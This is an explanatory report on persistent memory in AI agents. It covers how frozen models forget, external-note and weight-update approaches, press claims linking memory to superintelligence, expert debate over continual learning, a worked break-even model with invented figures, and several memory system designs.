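# Persistent memory in AI agents: its effect on performance and its place in forecasts of general intelligence

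## What persistent memory is, and who calls it the key to superintelligence

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent keeps after a working session ends and can use in later sessions. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or searching a mailbox, then software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is over. This software, called the harness, also supplies the tools and controls what text the model receives. Most agents run on models that their developers do not alter after release, so an agent loses whatever it works out in one session unless the harness stores it and brings it back in a later one.

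Some people treat persistent memory as one useful feature among many. Others think its absence is what separates today's systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work, or even from superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people at nearly all of it. Some of the disagreement arises because writers define both terms differently.

### Why a deployed model forgets

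A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit of its neural network influences another. Training adjusts these numbers, but it stops before release, and the weights are "frozen" from then on. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of a user who praises a model during a chat, which leaves the weights unchanged. The newsletter Stratechery reports that Anthropic's model Claude could not make sense of current prices for computer memory chips and kept advising the newsletter's author to wait for them to fall, because its knowledge of prices dated from its training.

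Developers freeze the weights partly because, if every conversation could change them, malicious users could push the model towards racist output. Transformer adds that even well-meaning users would probably erode the original training. Networks that train on new material also tend to lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A frozen model can still use new information if it is in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. For example, a model can apply a company's expense policy as soon as the policy is in the window. This is called in-context learning, and it improves the model's output without changing its weights. OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020, and windows have since become much larger. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Transformer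 puts at roughly 25 novels.

An agent fills even a large window quickly, since every file it opens and every result it gets back adds text. When the window is nearly full, the harness has to drop the oldest material or replace it with a summary, and both lose detail. The whole window is cleared at the end of the session, so the next session starts with the same weights and an empty window.

Chatbots that seem to remember their users use external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases outside the model. The harness copies text from these back into the context window. Transformer compares this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and can only check his notes, including clues he tattoos on his body.

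### Two places to keep an experience

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents through chains of professional assignments, comes with a compact notation for all this. An agent at stage $n$ has weights $\theta_n$ and a stored state $s_n$, which covers everything it retains outside the weights: notes, saved procedures, records of past cases. It then has some experience $e_n$, such as a record of its actions, their results and any feedback. An update rule $U_n$ turns the old pair into a new one:

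$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Without the subscripts, $(\theta, s)$ becomes $U(\theta, s, e)$. The index $n$ counts updates, and one job may contain several of them. For an agent whose model is frozen, the rule reduces to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

so that all the learning has to happen in $s$.

Continual learning means getting better through a sequence of experiences while keeping what one learned before, by either route. The equation doesn't guarantee this, since an update can leave the new pair worse than the old one. *Continual Learning Exam* stresses that a persistent state gives an agent continuity but does not by itself show that the agent has become more capable. In the equation, the update rule matters as much as the storage, because somebody or something has to decide what to save and in what form. *Continual Learning Exam* reports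 that in current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex, predefined workflows do most of this, with some room for the agent to choose.

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes internal from external memory. External memory includes text records, more structured stores, and indexes that let software search by similarity of meaning. Internal memory is slightly broader than $\theta$ because it includes the temporary calculations that a model holds while it processes a text. Those calculations are normally lost when the session ends, so internal memory is not necessarily persistent.

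### An agent that does the monthly accounts

Suppose an agent closes a company's books every month. It collects invoices and bank statements, assigns each payment to an account, checks that the totals agree and sends a report to the finance manager. In January it enters a €12,000 software licence, valid for the whole year, as a January cost. The manager sends the report back because the company spreads such costs over the months they cover, which here means €1,000 a month. The agent also loses time on totals that don't match, until it finds that one bank writes its dates with the day first. Together, these events make up $e$.

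Without memory, the pair $(\theta, s)$ is the same at the end of January as it was at the start. When an annual insurance premium arrives in February, the agent books the whole amount to that month. It also loses as much time on the same bank's dates as it did in January. The model may be very good at accounting, but its training data never included this company's habits. The manager could paste the policy into the instructions every month, but would then be serving as the agent's memory.

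With stored notes, January ends in $(\theta, s')$. The harness has saved a line about licences and another about the bank, and in February it loads them into the context window. Whether this helps depends on several steps, any of which can fail. The agent has to write a correct note and make it general enough to cover similar cases. "Spread annual licences over twelve months", for example, does not mention insurance. The harness then has to retrieve the note at the right moment, and the model has to act on it. After two years there may be hundreds of notes, including some about a bank the company has since left. Rewriting them into fewer, more general notes is called consolidation, and a careless rewrite can turn a fact about one case into a false general rule. One advantage of notes is that the manager can read them and delete the bad ones.

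When the weights change, January ends in $(\theta', s)$. Someone has trained the model on the corrected books, so in February it doesn't need to look anything up. If the training worked, the model treats annual costs the way this company does, perhaps including the insurance premium that no note mentioned. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, founders of the start-up Engram, want to build roughly this. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an account of their podcast appearance, they aim for a model that knows a company the way an employee of several years does.

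Updating a model's weights raises other difficulties. A single correction from a manager provides little training data. A bad lesson in the weights is hard to find and harder to remove, and the update may damage something unrelated. The same model also usually serves thousands of customers, who do not want it to apply each other's accounting policies. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a partial solution that leaves the base model frozen and trains a small set of extra weights on top of it. Transformer compares these weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but cannot turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

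To test whether memory helped, the company can give the same agent the same twelve months of accounts twice, once in a stateful run, where it carries something over from earlier jobs, and once in a stateless run, where it starts each month afresh. Comparing December's accounts with January's wouldn't isolate the effect of memory, because December may have been an easier month. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score, and it can be zero or negative. If the stateful agent closes 10 of the 12 months correctly and the stateless one closes 7, the gain is 25 percentage points.

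### Remembering a person and learning a job

Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory, user-centric and agent-centric. User-centric memory holds facts about a person, such as goals, preferences and constraints. It might record that the finance manager wants a one-page report on the first working day. Agent-centric memory holds the agent's own experience and the methods it has learned from that experience, such as how to trace a mismatch between two ledgers, a skill that would be just as useful at another company.

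The border is not sharp. The rule about licences came from one manager, but the accounts are wrong without it. The *Continual Learning Exam* lists user context as one of five kinds of knowledge that an agent can carry from one assignment to the next, along with tools and skills, strategy, domain knowledge, and data from earlier work.

Still, the distinction matters when interpreting evidence. LoCoMo, a widely used memory test, asks a model questions about a long history of past conversations. *Continual Learning Exam* objects that this tests recall and reasoning over the history, but not whether the retained knowledge improves later work. The accounts agent could repeat word for word what the manager said about licences in January and still put the insurance premium in the wrong place.

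### What Altman said, and what the headlines made of it

Memory became a headline subject in December 2025 because of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 18 December, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025) published an interview with him for the Big Technology Podcast, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*. Altman said that even the best personal assistant cannot remember every word you have ever spoken or have read every document you have written. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* quotes him as saying that "no human has infinite, perfect memory" and that AI "is definitely gonna be able to do that". He described today's version as "still very crude, very early". He also wanted systems to pick up small preferences that users never state, which he called "super powerful", according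 to Briefly's *This is the key breakthrough AI still requires to reach superintelligence*, a digest of a Business Insider article.

In these quotations, Altman describes a very good personal assistant and never uses the word "superintelligence", which comes from the press coverage. Business Insider ran its story as *AI still needs a breakthrough in one key area to reach superintelligence*, and the line below the headline suggested that solving memory "may be the key to unlocking superintelligence". The Independent opened by reporting that Altman had predicted the next big breakthrough towards "superhuman" AI, but nothing it quotes from him links memory to superhuman AI. Kantrowitz (2025), who interviewed Altman, gave a more commercial reading in *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*. He presented the memory plan as a feature of ChatGPT and a potential moat, because users will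 find it hard to leave a chatbot that holds a record of years of their decisions.

Altman also talked about learning in the same interview, separately from memory. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, he observed that a model cannot notice a gap in its abilities, learn overnight and come back better. This remark comes much closer to supporting the headlines than the one about "infinite, perfect memory", because it concerns agent-centric learning rather than a record of the user's information, such as emails.

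Both Briefly and MENA TECH's *“Memory” emerges as a key focus in superintelligence debate* add their own reason for the link, noting that human working memory is closely tied to general intelligence. But working memory is the ability to hold and use information during a task. Its nearest counterpart in an agent is the context window, which a bigger permanent archive does not directly enlarge, so the analogy does not support the claim that persistent memory is the key to superintelligence.

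### Who does make the strong claim

Andrew Pignanelli's view is closer to the headlines. He is associated with the claim that memory is the "final step before AGI", but MENA TECH's paraphrase of his blog post is milder, calling memory a key step on the path, and a key step may have several others after it. According to MENA TECH, he argues that longer context windows improve performance but are not enough, and that systems need better ways to organise, store and retrieve what they have encountered. He sees a particular weakness in episodic memory, the ability to form and recall records of specific events over long periods.

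Pignanelli co-founded The General Intelligence Company, which sells agents to businesses. The company's post *Announcing Cofounder 1.5 and our $8.7 Million Seed Round* (2025), dated ten days before the Altman interview, describes a product meant to run whole departments, from engineering to support. Bowden (2025), in *The General Intelligence Company Raises $8.7M to Fully Automate Businesses*, reports a plan to demonstrate, by 2026, a software company run entirely by agents. An agent that runs a department for months needs memory far more than a chatbot does. Pignanelli is therefore well placed to see the problem, but he also gains if customers and investors think it is decisive. The same is true of Engram's founders. According to Sequoia Capital, they see memory and continual learning, rather than raw intelligence, as the real bottleneck in AI.

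Some people hold this view for reasons other than commercial interest. Transformer cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. On the other side, it quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. Stratechery does not call either Claude or OpenAI's Astra AGI because their weights do not update, and no quantity of notes would meet that test. But it is willing to consider that AGI arrived in early 2025 in the form of a harness, Claude Code, whose notes in text files were "in very crude form, memory", in which case notes may already have been enough.

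### Three claims to test

Three separate claims run through this debate, often within a single article:

1. Persistent memory makes agents better at their work.
2. The lack of it is the main thing holding agents back.
3. Supplying it would be enough for general intelligence.

In the quoted remarks, Altman makes little more than a version of the first claim, for personal assistants. Engram's founders make the second claim. "Final step before AGI", taken literally, is the third.

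Each of these claims needs separate evidence. A gain from memory on realistic jobs would support the first. The second requires comparing memory with other remedies. If the accounts agent fails mostly because it gives up halfway through long reconciliations, perfect notes about licences will not fix that, but a better model with no memory might. Progress by frozen models is also relevant, especially growth in their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Even if memory were the main obstacle today, removing that obstacle could expose another, so evidence for the second claim would not establish the third.

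Superintelligence requires still more. *Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes accumulating task knowledge from recursive self-improvement, in which retained changes improve the improvement process itself. In the paper's notation, self-improvement requires something in $s_{n+1}$ to make $U_{n+1}$ a better rule than $U_n$. An agent with a flawless record of every invoice it had handled would have an enormous $s$, but might be no better at learning from the next one.

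## Theoretical arguments for and against memory as the missing ingredient

The oldest argument for giving an agent memory comes from the mathematics of decision-making and predates language models by decades. It is a proof that an agent that cannot see its whole situation sometimes needs to remember its past to choose well. This supports only the first of the three claims. People who make the two larger claims add premises about why employees are worth hiring and how much there is to know.

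### When the present observation is not enough

The usual model of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) defines it as a tuple $(S, s_i, A, P, Z, O)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, $s_i$ is the starting state, $A$ is the set of actions, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state after an action. The agent receives an observation from the set $Z$ rather than seeing the state itself, and $O$ gives the probability of each observation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation, while a history-dependent policy can use everything the agent has seen and done.

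Two steps are enough to separate them. In the first, the agent passes a sign that points up or down with equal probability, and all it can do is walk on. In the second, it stands at a junction that looks the same whatever the sign said. It earns 1 for turning the way the sign pointed and 0 otherwise. (This is a cut-down T-maze, a classic memory test that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes with a corridor of ten squares.) At the junction, a memoryless policy comes down to one number, the probability $q$ of turning up, and its expected reward is

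$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No choice of $q$ changes this. An agent that remembers the sign, which takes one bit, earns 1 every time. In the accounts agent's case, the manager's correction in January corresponds to the sign, and the insurance premium in February corresponds to the junction.

The penalty can be much larger than half a point. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe a world with two states that look identical. Action A pays $R$ in the first state and moves the agent to the second, where A pays $-R$ and leaves the agent stuck. Action B does the reverse. An agent that alternates between them collects $R$ at every step, after at worst one bad start. An agent that always picks the same action gets $R$ once, if it is lucky, and then $-R$ forever. If $\gamma$ is the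 discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later, this agent falls short of the best possible return by

$$\frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma}$$

which grows without limit as $R$ does. Tossing a coin at each step averages zero, which is better but still far from the best.

*My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so storing a response to each one is infeasible. But an agent can replace the history with a belief, a probability for each state given everything so far, without losing anything. Sometimes it needs even less: *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) cites a maze in which a single bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy. The theory therefore gives no special support to the "infinite, perfect memory" that Altman described. An agent needs the part of its past that bears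 on the next decision, and storing everything is only one way to keep it.

The theory does not require changing weights either. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a memoryless learner some bits that it could set, clear and read back as part of its next observation. In one of their problems, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is carrying anything. One bit is enough if the cart sets it at the unloading point, clears it at the loading point, and drives right while it is set and left while it is clear. Given enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the combined system optimal. A frozen model with a notes file works in much the same way, so notes could in principle be sufficient. But someone has to find that best policy, including the rules for what to write down. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*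 notes that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case.

Longer context windows help only up to a point. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) uses the T-maze as a counterexample to methods that keep only the most recent part of the history. Once the sign at the start of the corridor has dropped out of that part, the remaining history shows the agent's position but not which way to turn. A harness that deletes the oldest text creates the same problem if the corridor is longer than the context window.

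None of this shows how often real work resembles a T-maze. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) compared memoryless and history-dependent policies on a collection of test problems and reported a surprising result: the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-dependent one in 60% of them. Language-model agents also have an advantage over a memoryless policy, because the context window holds the history of the current session. Persistent memory matters only if something from an earlier session is relevant to the decision and the agent cannot recover it now. The accounts agent might work out the policy from the twelve equal instalments in January's corrected ledger, in which case the ledger serves as its memory, whether or not anybody designed it to.

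### Patel's argument from what makes workers useful

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence. He says language models do not improve in this way, since users are stuck with the abilities a model has on release and can only adjust its instructions. A model can therefore beat the average person on a first attempt and still be a worse employee after six months. In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he writes that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the rate sceptics predict.

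His evidence comes from the hundred-plus hours he estimates he spent building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips for social media and help him write essays. These are short text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He still employs a person to rewrite transcripts because that person learns what he likes. To explain why better instructions don't close the gap, he imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He argues that no student could learn to play Charlie Parker just by reading the notes, however good they became.

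One of Patel's own examples complicates the second premise. When he writes an essay with a model, its first four or so paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions improve after he rewrites them. The improvement disappears when the session ends, so the model can learn his style but doesn't retain it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests saving a set of such corrections and loading them at the start of the next session. Patel also complains that the coding agent Claude Code will undo an optimisation they worked out together, because the harness dropped the reason for it when summarising the session. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do, though he admits he doesn't know whether this works yet.

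Both remedies are persistent memory in the form of text. The two men agree that agents in these cases need to retain something, but disagree about whether writing it down is enough. The saxophone is the harder case because much of the skill is difficult to put into words. Even there, Mowshowitz isn't sure that Patel is right if the student has millions of tokens of instructions and software tools, and can be returned to the same mental state for another try. He is confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the instrument.

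In his December essay, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her job involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Engineers probably could train a model to do this, but Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A person picks such things up from a few remarks. Showing that engineers can teach a machine any particular skill doesn't answer his objection, which is about the effort each lesson takes.

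Mowshowitz also addresses cost, replying that training people is expensive too. Some employees bring in no net profit for years, and American doctors need a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency. He thinks few companies have put comparable effort into a single AI "employee". He cites an estimate of one hour of learning for every two hours of work, with slightly less than half of the learning done on the job, but it comes from Claude Opus and so doesn't carry much weight. The comparison with human training is fair for skills that a company will use for years, but it is less helpful for the biologist's slides, where the preparation may change before the company has recovered the cost of training.

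The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose response Mowshowitz reprints, accepts that learning on the job is very useful but doubts the second claim, that missing memory is the main thing holding agents back. He thinks that for most useful tasks, something else gets in the way first. In software engineering, for example, models of mid-2025 could not match people who had three hours, typically because the models were poor agents or simply confused. As models get less confused, however, the share of failures that comes from not knowing the customer should rise, so Greenblatt could have been right in 2025 and Patel could be right later.

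Greenblatt also disputes that human learning is different in kind. A worker notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, which resembles reinforcement learning, the training method that strengthens whatever earned a reward. In his view, current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but both are differences of degree. If he is right, the gap could close gradually without anyone inventing a separate memory system.

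Patel also generalises from his own business, which may not be representative. Mowshowitz thinks that Patel's work is unusually hard to automate and that most white-collar hours don't depend on slowly accumulated understanding. Patel believes that nearly every job involves daily judgement based on local context, but neither man offers data. The accounts example suggests that even routine work has local rules, although a new employee might learn most of them in a week.

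### Would scale make the problem disappear?

Nathan Lambert's *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* rejects Patel's standard that models should learn as people do. Lambert thinks this repeats the mistake of critics who said that models could not reason because they did not reason like humans. He compares current models to the Wright brothers' aircraft, which flew without copying birds, and thinks the industry should now work towards its equivalent of the 737 as fast as it can. He says that models already pick up subtle context quickly and that ChatGPT's memory feature has become far better for him. He argues that if developers keep scaling their systems, the result will be indistinguishable from human learning, "for free".

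He also writes that language-model systems will learn continually, but not like humans. The two statements are consistent if he means that the behaviour will look the same while the mechanism differs. On that reading, he argues against the need for a new kind of learning algorithm but not against persistent memory, since ChatGPT's memory feature is an example of it.

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing by a factor of 30 a year and describes very long contexts as one route to continual learning. If an agent accumulates 40,000 tokens every working day, a window of 2 million tokens would hold 50 days of work. Another year of growth at that rate would extend this to 1,500 working days, longer than many people stay in a job. That growth may not continue, and Epoch AI warns that without a lot of progress in hardware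 and algorithms, running models over such long contexts will be too slow or too expensive.

Even if six years of work fit into the window, the model might also not use it well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that earlier models paid too much attention to irrelevant stored notes. In one small test, Claude ignored a stray note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The essay predicts that this will keep improving as models get more intelligent, which is a more cautious version of Lambert's position. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises a different problem, that nothing transfers information from the context window into the weights. A bigger window delays the loss of the agent's experience but does not provide a way to make that transfer.

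Mowshowitz's main disagreement with Patel does not depend on any of this. Patel estimates that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many tasks but could not act as employees. Mowshowitz answers that models stuck at roughly their current level could still transform the economy, since businesses would reorganise their work around what the models do well. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that AI without continual learning has limited economic importance. It doesn't address the claim that such AI falls short of general intelligence, and Mowshowitz agrees that continual learning remains unsolved. They also disagree less than it seems, because losing even 20% of white-collar jobs would be an enormous change by most standards.

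### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel argues that a model able to learn on the job as well as a person, a milestone he gave even odds by 2032, might "functionally become a superintelligence" quite quickly, with no further improvement in algorithms. A developer could run many copies of it in different jobs, and the copies, unlike people, could combine what they learn. One model would then be learning how to do every job in the world. This is the strongest argument in the debate for something like the third claim.

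This argument, however, assumes an agent that learns as flexibly as a human, which is much more than an agent with a reliable archive. It also assumes that the copies have a way to merge their lessons. In his December essay, Patel passes on a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents go out to work and bring their experience back to a central model that trains on all of it in batches. But Patel also argued that employees' most valuable knowledge is specific to one company, and such knowledge gains least from pooling. For example, knowing that one firm spreads its software licences over twelve months doesn't help at another firm that books them at once, and a central model that averages the two lessons could get both firms wrong. General skills, such as tracing a mismatch between ledgers, would pool much better.

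Patel later qualified his argument. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth may see nothing important that the others missed. He suspects the returns follow a power law in the number of copies. He gives no exponent, but if pooled skill grew with the 0.3 power of the number of copies, going from a thousand to a million would multiply it by about 8. He also doesn't expect the first company with a working method to pull far ahead of its rivals, because early versions will be flawed and competitors will copy them.

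Greenblatt based his objection on computing power, estimating that a human lifetime takes perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. He expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes. If a machine could learn as much from each experience as the best people do, with the same amount of computation, vastly superhuman systems would follow almost at once. He concluded that machines will either learn less from each experience or need far more computation to learn as much, and that in the latter case superintelligence might arrive less rapidly.

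Even if the pooling works, breadth is only part of superintelligence. A model that had learned every profession to the standard of a competent practitioner would know more than any person and might find connections between fields that nobody else is in a position to see, but it would not necessarily be a better mathematician than the best mathematicians. Patel expects it to improve further through experience, since that is how people improve. But people also plateau after years of practice, and there is nothing in his argument to show that a pooled learner would not.

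### A world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed defend a more general thesis, the "big world hypothesis". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their 2024 statement that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". If so, no amount of training before release can prepare an agent for everything it will encounter.

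Sutton lays out the reasoning in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The world must be far more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents, so whatever an agent knows is a severe approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to keep learning when it arrives somewhere new. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

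The interviewers asked Sutton and Javed why, if developers can generate unlimited synthetic data, they can't prepare an agent for everything in advance. Sutton answered that any simulator is tiny compared with the real world, and that no synthetic data could tell him what the people in front of him were thinking. When the interviewers mentioned self-driving cars, which learned largely in simulation, Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it departed from reality. He said he would rather the agent learned its own simulator and corrected it from experience.

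How much the world's size matters depends on whether its complexity grows faster than the agent's capacity. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyzes this for a decision-maker with limited memory. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the problem, the loss from imperfect decisions eventually falls to zero. If memory grows no faster than complexity, then under an additional assumption the decisions eventually get worse, even though the decision-maker has more memory. Sutton and Javed expect the second case. They argue that the computing power that makes bigger models possible also makes the world more complicated, which is plausible when much of an agent's world consists of other agents running on the same hardware.

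A rival view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, holds that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* observes that if this is true, an agent trained on a rich enough range of simulated worlds should transfer to the real one without further learning. That may hold for general knowledge such as physics or accounting standards, but even a perfect general model wouldn't contain particular facts such as what the finance manager decided yesterday.

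Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to turn the idea into a theorem. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, which is its world. The size of its internal state limits what it can do, so there are always patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce. That much holds for any agent of this kind. Their more striking result is that an agent is "suboptimal if it stops learning", but they prove it only for agents with a special goal called interactivity:

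$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, here the agent's own future inputs and outputs. An agent scores well if its behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Since nobody can compute $K$ in general, Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They take the errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment and subtract the errors of one that keeps learning. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on an agent whose goal is to keep correct books, because it covers a goal that rewards learning directly. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other tasks.

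If the hypothesis is true, something in the pair $(\theta, s)$ has to keep changing, but it need not be $\theta$. An agent could have a fixed general model and keep notes on its own environment. Sutton and Javed reject this compromise. Javed allows that some personal context can be stored outside the weights, but he cites people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, and they take two or three years to relearn to walk by watching their feet. A written instruction to watch their feet would not have been enough. Sutton adds that the original training involved forming new concepts, and he wants that process to continue after release. This is the best reason in the debate for thinking that there is a limit to what an agent can learn through written notes, but it applies to jobs that demand new concepts or skills, not to learning a bank's date format.

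### When memory pays for itself

A world that keeps changing gives agents a reason to learn and also makes their old notes wrong. The following model, which is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers, puts the two effects together. An agent does $N$ jobs in the same setting. Each takes $b$ hours of actual work, plus $d$ hours to learn the setting if the agent doesn't know it. A stateless agent learns the setting every time and needs

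$$N(b+d)$$

hours. A stateful agent learns it once. On each later job it spends $m$ hours reading its memory, and with probability $p$ the memory is stale. It then has to learn the setting again, at a cost of $d$, and repair damage that takes $w$ hours. Its expected total is

$$(b+d) + (N-1)\,[\,b + m + p(d+w)\,]$$

Memory saves time if $m + p(d+w) < d$, or equivalently if

$$p < \frac{d-m}{d+w}$$

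For 50 jobs with $b=2$, $d=3$, $m=0.2$ and $w=2$, the stateless agent needs 250 hours. The stateful agent needs 137.3 hours if its memory is stale one time in ten, but 259.8 hours if it is stale six times in ten, which is longer than starting afresh on every job. The two agents break even when memory is stale 56% of the time ($p=0.56$), and this threshold falls quickly as mistakes take longer to fix. If fixing the result of acting on a stale note takes 10 hours, memory has to be correct almost four times in five to break even.

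The model also shows how memory competes with a better model. Suppose a new release can learn the setting in one hour instead of three:

| Hours to learn the setting | Stateless | Stateful, 10% stale | Stateful, 60% stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 137.3 | 259.8 |
| 1 | 150 | 125.5 | 199 |

Without memory, the better model achieves most of the gain that good memory gave the old one. Adding memory to the better model saves 24.5 hours, compared with 112.7 for the old one. This illustrates Lambert's argument, which works only if $d$ falls as models improve. If the missing information is a manager's unstated preference, even a more capable model can't learn it until the manager objects.

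Memory cannot reduce the total below the time the work itself takes, which is 100 hours in this example. An agent that knows everything about the company but can't do the accounts gains nothing from its notes, so a large saving would not support the third claim. Patel would object that the model treats $b$ as fixed, even though people get faster and better at the work itself. If each job took 1% less time than the one before, the 100 hours would shrink to about 79. Patel uses "learning on the job" to mean this kind of improvement, which continues long after the agent has learned the setting.

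## Experiments that compare the same agent with and without external memory

The break-even calculation assumed that the right note exists and that the agent reads it. Only experiments can show how often this happens in real systems and whether it helps. The most useful experiments run the same model on the same tasks with and without external memory. But many of them test memory within one long task, which is only indirect evidence about memory that lasts across sessions.

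### How a note gets written and found again

In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) divide the process into seven stages. The harness takes in raw material, such as messages and tool results, and cuts it into single turns, fixed-size chunks or whole sessions. It converts each unit into a memory record, which it stores. For a new job, it searches the store, pastes what it finds into the prompt and calls the model. The seventh stage is maintenance, which includes merging duplicates and resolving contradictions. None of the systems Omri and colleagues evaluated deletes old records by default, so their stores keep growing.

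An agent can write to memory during a session, at the end of it or in the background afterwards. Background writing is convenient, but the next session may start before the last one's notes are stored. Omri and colleagues found that writing up a session took about a millisecond for the simplest system they measured and around ten seconds for some of the elaborate ones, occasionally more than 100 seconds.

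Most harnesses search in one of two ways. A keyword index such as BM25, a ranking formula older than language models, scores each record by the words it shares with the query. An embedding model instead converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The harness then compares the query's vector $q$ with each record's vector $m$, typically by cosine similarity:

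$$\text{sim}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\|q\|\,\|m\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The highest-scoring records go into the context window. When the accounts agent comes to the insurance premium in February, a keyword search finds the note about software licences only if the query and the note share a word such as "annual". An embedding search may find it because both texts concern costs paid in advance. Neither method checks whether the note applies to the premium.

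### Four designs

The simplest design keeps the full history in the context window. Nothing gets lost in note-taking, but the model must reprocess it all for each question. Omri and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini took roughly 38 seconds per question with histories of about 360,000 tokens. Models also tend to miss facts in the middle of a long text.

In the second design, the model edits its own notepad. Letta, one of the systems in the same study, has a compact core memory and a larger archive, and gives the model tools to read and write both. The accounts agent would call one tool to save the rule about licences and another to search the archive in February. This is flexible, but it depends on the model calling the tools when it should.

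*Mem0* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite each turn of a conversation as short, self-contained facts. For each new fact, the system looks up similar facts in the store, then adds the new one or updates or deletes an old one. If the manager announces in June that the company will now book small licences at once, Mem0 should revise January's rule instead of storing a second rule that contradicts it. Retrieval is then a single embedding search, with no further call to a language model.

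The fourth design stores advice about how to do the work, which Huang and colleagues call procedural memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, maintains a playbook that grows with practice. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes ACE as a cycle of generation, reflection and curation, in which the agent attempts tasks, a model examines the attempts, and the lessons go into the playbook. *ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts general strategies from successes and failures. It also lets the agent attempt a task several times, because comparing good attempts with bad ones is informative.

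Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, tackle a weakness of similarity search, which is that a note can resemble the current task and still be useless. MemRL retrieves in two phases, filtering out irrelevant memories and then favouring strategies that have earned good results before. A running average illustrates the idea. If $u$ is a note's usefulness and $r$ is 1 when a task that used it succeeds and 0 when the task fails, then

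$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha(r-u)$$

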